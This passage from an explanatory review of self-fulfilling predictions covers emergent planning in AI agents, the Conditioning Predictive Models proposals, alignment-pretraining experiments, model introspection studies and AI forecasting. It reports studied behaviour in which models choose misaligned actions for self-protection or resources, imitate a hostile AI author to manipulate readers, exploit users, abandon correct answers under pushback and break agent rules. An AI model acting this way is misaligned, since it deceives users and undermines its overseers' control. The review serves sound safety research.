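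Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went further in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. Nobody had given the agent a planning procedure. The researchers used probes to read off the direction in which the agent planned to move or push a box at each square. The plans appeared before the agent carried them out and improved when it had extra time to compute. When the researchers altered the internal activity that represented a plan, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The agent's planning resembled a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once.

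In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) examined the connections inside a similar Sokoban network. They found that the network extends paths from both ends. When a path meets an obstacle, the network removes the path's last few steps so that another path can replace it.

These networks learned from playing games, so they show that training can produce search, but not that training on prediction does. Language models are closer to pure predictors. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They traced how each word depended on the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began writing the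 second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other models may complete the same poem without planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets out causal tests for whether a model chooses a later word in advance and writes towards it. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised its rhymes. On short programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, and it could switch between the two from one word to the next.

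That study also compared Gemma before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and found that this training refined planning that was already there. This is the most relevant result for a pure predictor, because the earlier version had learned only to predict text. But planning a few words ahead directly serves the training objective, since it helps a model predict text by people who plan their sentences. A daemon would also need an aim that persists from one question to the next and that it would sometimes pursue even when doing so made its predictions less accurate. The probes and interventions in these experiments were designed to detect the next moves in a game or the next words in a text, and would not have detected such an aim.

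## Language models that predict text about themselves

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a fixed collection of text, mostly from the internet, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. In post-training, they train it to reply as a helpful assistant, usually with example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people like or that complete a task.

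### From predicting to acting

Pretraining uses a fixed dataset, so it doesn't select for self-fulfilling predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and several colleagues, says that it doesn't select against them either. The model's own predictions could not have changed any outcome in the training text, so the text doesn't teach the model to allow for such effects or to ignore them. But the text does include people discussing how others will react to a forecast, and the model may learn to reason in the same way.

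Reinforcement learning is different because it rewards a model for the results of its output. When training credits early steps with later rewards, the credit argument from *Partial Agency* no longer applies. Some models trained on user feedback have already learned to exploit their users.

It is unclear whether a language model still counts as a predictor after post-training. Hubinger and his co-authors describe two possibilities. Post-training may only narrow the model's predictions, so that it predicts what a helpful assistant would write. Or it may produce a system that no longer works by prediction, in which case their safety proposals for predictors wouldn't apply. In 2023 they didn't know when reinforcement learning has each effect.

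Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured one change that post-training makes. They had five post-trained models read their own and the other four models' replies to the same 20 prompts, and recorded how uncertain each model was about the next token. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. The one pretrained model they tested this way, an earlier version of one of the five, showed no such gap.

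The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). At about 70 billion parameters it was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats (a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 0.69 nats). Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested one model at successive stages of its training. The gap first appeared after training on example conversations written by other people or systems, so a model doesn't have to train on its own output to respond to it differently.

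Part of the explanation is that the models keep track of how surprising each incoming token is, given what they had predicted, and become more confident when there are few surprises. A model's own text usually contains few surprising tokens. This mechanism doesn't require a concept of "me", so it is compatible with Maxwell's dualist predictor. When asked directly, the models could also report whether somebody else had written the start of their reply, but they used a different internal mechanism for this.

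### Asking for text from the future

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes to get useful work out of a predictor by choosing its prompts carefully. A prompt acts as the beginning of a document, and the model predicts how documents that begin that way continue. Operators who want better AI safety research might ask for an article that a research forum will publish in 2050.

The prompt shows only that a document claims to come from 2050. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, tended to write such articles as someone living in the present would. A related model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. Developers might correct this by attaching a genuine date and web address to every training document.

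A model that did predict the future could create a more serious problem, because the most likely author of an excellent article from 2050 may be an AI. Hubinger and his co-authors compare this to a record of an exceptionally strong game of chess. The players were probably human if the game was played in 1990, but at least one was almost certainly a computer if it was played in 2022. GPT-3.5 finished one article about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", although its post-training as an assistant may have influenced this.

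If the likely author of a text is an AI with harmful aims, the model will output its best prediction of what that AI would write, which may include text designed to manipulate the reader. The output can be harmful even if the model is less capable than the AI it imitates. Similarly, a human researcher would give bad advice if he did his best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

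The danger depends on how unlikely people are to write the requested text. Suppose operators ask for a complete solution to a hard problem, and the model assigns a one in a million chance to people publishing one next year and a one in 10,000 chance to a hostile AI already existing and publishing a fake one. The hostile AI is then 100 times as likely to be the author, so about 99 per cent of the model's answers will imitate it. If people had a 1 per cent chance of publishing a solution, only about 1 per cent of the answers would imitate the hostile AI.

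People in the future will also consult predictors. To predict an article from 2050, the model may have to predict the output of its own successors, which may be predicting one another. It might end this regress with a rough guess, or it might look for a prediction that would still be accurate after being published. People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan if the model predicted that it would end in disaster, so a prediction that needs their cooperation to come true has to look good to them, whether or not the outcome is good. Other predictions can be self-fulfilling even if they look bad. For example, an investor who hears that the market will fall does better to sell, even if selling hurts everyone else.

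Another problem arises if the model concludes that it wrote the text it is continuing. Whatever it writes next is then a correct prediction of what it would write next, so accuracy no longer constrains it. Language models routinely read their own output, because they feed each token they generate back in as input. Hubinger and his co-authors want the model to treat every input as a document found on the internet, no matter who wrote it. They expect developers to work on this problem anyway, since a model that predicts only itself is useless.

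### Choosing a safer world to predict

Most strategies in *Conditioning Predictive Models* try to make a human author more likely. Operators could ask only about the next few months, when fewer powerful AI systems will exist. But people are less likely to make a major advance in a few months, which makes an AI author more plausible again.

They could instead describe a future in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to continue the work. This makes it less likely that anyone builds a powerful AI later, but it can't rule out one that already exists, because such an AI could have faked the evidence.

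Training a model only on old text and asking it about the past avoids that problem, but the model then has less to learn from and operators can't use it to predict the future. If the training data includes recent text and the operators ask about an altered past, the data contradicts the events they describe. The model may then treat the request as fiction, or as a sign that somebody has manipulated the record.

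Operators could also divide the research into many small pieces and request each one separately, so that no single request is very unlikely. But they can't feed one answer into the next request, because a year's research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. The risk also grows with the number of answers. If each answer independently has a 1 per cent chance of imitating a hostile AI, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 63 per cent.

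Removing all AI-written text from the training data might teach the model never to predict an AI author. But the filter would probably miss some of that text, and a capable AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, the operators could borrow the counterfactual oracle's random draw and ask the model to predict what happens if nobody reads its answer. But other predictors in that world might forecast what the answer would have been, and people might act on their forecasts. Hubinger and his co-authors therefore think the model should predict a world with no powerful AI systems. Even that may fail if the model represents its own existence and assumes in every prediction that it was created.

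They accept that no prompt can safely produce work beyond what a very capable group of people could do in, say, five years, because the only plausible author of such work is an AI. They hope that work up to that level would be enough to help make the next generation of models safe.

### How one model's output becomes another's training data

Models also influence their successors more slowly, through the internet. People publish text written by models and text about how models behave, and developers train the next model on both. This is a form of the repeated retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied. If a chatbot threatens a user and the story spreads, the next model will be trained on many accounts of chatbots making threats, and may learn that chatbots behave this way.

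In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether public writing about AI affects a model's behaviour. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds, which made up about 9 per cent of the text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. These documents showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well under pressure for the other.

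They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one example, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned choice always offered an AI some advantage, such as more resources or protection from being shut down. The synthetic documents covered situations like 2,671 of these, but none were written for the other 1,503.

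| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions that the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples affect models is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do. The added stories of bad behaviour raised the rate by only six points and had no effect on questions they didn't cover. Still, ordinary web text seems to make models worse, since removing most of the text about AI lowered both rates. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, perhaps because a model trained on almost no text about AI has no examples of an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

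All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with added stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct in post-training. So a single year of gloomy newspaper stories would not necessarily make the next assistant worse.

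Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and models trained on them scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability. The experiment is limited because Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once, used models far smaller than leading ones, and measured choices between two written options rather than actions. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning on tasks that developers now use to build agents.

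A model's expectations about AI assistants come true when it plays one, much like the belief about Bunthut's metal box. The experiment doesn't measure the other half of the loop, which is how much a model's behavior changes what people write about AI.

### What models can predict about themselves

Experiments on language models now bear on Maxwell and Hubinger's dispute about self-models, because researchers can test how well the models predict their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), for example, tests whether a model can name the first, second or third word of an answer it hasn't yet given, or predict what it would conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step.

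An outsider might also guess correctly how a model will behave, so a model's correct answer about itself isn't enough to show self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore requires the model to do better than another model that has the same outside information. *Looking Inward* (2024) had already made such a comparison. It trained one model to predict facts about its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the second did, which suggests that it had information about itself beyond the facts used to train both.

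*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in the two models' training data or in how they learn could produce the same result. It instead compared models that had nearly identical knowledge and no special training in self-prediction. It asked each model about language, for instance whether a sentence was grammatical, and checked the answers against the probabilities the model gave to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

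*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this dispute and offers a compromise. A model does predict itself better than it predicts other models, because the predictor and its target have all the same learned concepts, but this doesn't show that the model observes its own processing. Identical twins might similarly predict each other well without introspecting.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how 12 versions of language models behaved in nine evaluations, then asked each one to predict its own results. One evaluation recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many school and university subjects. A useful prediction would identify the subjects in which the model does this most often. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and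 behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Who made the prediction | What it had to go on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, about it | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
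| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

More information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself didn't. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did. The leading models in the sample were better than the smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at identifying their own peculiarities. Models also predicted harmful behaviour less often when the question was about "you" than when it was about a generic AI agent.

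Models often had something distinctive to know about themselves. They differed little in which academic subjects they found hard, but they differed greatly in when they broke the rules they had to follow as agents. The poor results on the longer agent tasks are less informative, though, because a model saw only the start of each task before making its prediction.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of their behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training. One round of training didn't make the predictions match the behaviour. Repeated rounds might eventually do so, as retraining sometimes does for performative predictions.

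Models do better at describing tendencies that developers have recently trained into them. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuned models could describe such tendencies without being trained to. For example, a model trained only on examples of risky bets might call itself a risk-taker. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) looked for the smallest change that produces this effect. A very small addition to the network (a "rank-1 adapter") was enough, and adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced the effect. The patterns were specific to each kind of behaviour, so they don't amount to a general sense of self.

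*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence that language models have privileged self-access mixed. Whether they have it matters less for self-fulfilling predictions, since a good general theory of AI assistants and their audiences may be enough to produce them.

### AI systems that forecast real events

Some companies now sell language models as forecasters, a use close to the original idea of an oracle. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and that other AIs came second and fifth. In February, Metaculus (2026) had said that humans were still ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the companies, cautions that such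 tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

Most of these systems are general-purpose language models inside a program that guides their research. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a user asked a system made by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system started three sub-agents and read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic says that, as far as it knows, the models behind the most successful systems were not explicitly trained in forecasting.

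Developers have begun to add such training. *Curating the Future* generated questions from past news stories and used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer them. It used a fixed archive of articles so that the model couldn't look up what happened next. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market. The model matched or beat the accuracy of o1, a leading OpenAI model of late 2024.

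The events were over before the model answered, so this training can't reward it for influencing them. Companies can also test different instructions on old questions, giving the system only the information available at the time, and keep the instructions that work best.

The scoring, by contrast, uses live events. Metaculus runs a continuously updated benchmark and tournaments for AI forecasters, with questions whose answers nobody yet knows. If a company kept whichever version scored best on live questions, its selection process would be an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. It would favour forecasts that influence the outcome only if forecasts could affect that outcome. A tournament entry will hardly affect whether a state restricts new data centres, but a forecast that many investors buy could move a share price.

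Some developers also trade on their systems' forecasts. According to Hindustan Times, one developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi. If developers trained a system on trading profits and let it act in the world, it would have the same incentive to influence outcomes as the Polymarket traders who moved the price of Bitcoin.

### Whether the forecasts change events

In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says that AI forecasts are "probably already having a small impact" because customers use them when they trade. The article also describes work for the British government and a large American company. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) raises the worry that AI forecasts could make the outcomes they predict more likely. Neither source measures how much these forecasts change events, and there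 seems to be no published estimate.

The closest study looks at an earlier step, whether language models have changed what human forecasters predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examines 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of language models, but also towards what eventually happened. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant effect. For every 10 points of difference between the crowd and the models, the crowd moved an estimated 0.2 points towards the models, with a plausible range from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points towards them.

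The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also used forecasts from models that didn't exist in early 2023, so those forecasts are only a proxy for whatever advice people received then. Metaculus users are skilled forecasters who have less reason than most people to defer to a machine.

Spiro also found that the errors of three models from different companies were strongly correlated across 568 questions, with an average correlation of 0.77. If most people consult models that make similar mistakes, the public may in effect rely on one forecaster, and asking a second model gives little protection against an error in the first.

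A company could measure how much publishing its forecasts affects outcomes by publishing forecasts on a random half of a large set of similar questions and keeping the rest secret. Any systematic difference in outcomes between the two halves would be due to publication. This method uses the counterfactual oracle's random draw to estimate the response function instead of to train the system.

Forecasters could also estimate their own effect by giving separate probabilities for what happens if the forecast is published and if it isn't. Current systems may not be able to do this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasters, tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought AIs had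 yet to match the best humans at such questions, and the institute was preparing a new test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast might not reveal the effect of publication. A system may learn that banks often fail after somebody publishes an alarming forecast, because people publish alarming forecasts about weak banks. To know whether its own forecast would cause a run, the system has to separate the effect of publishing a forecast from the reasons for publishing it.
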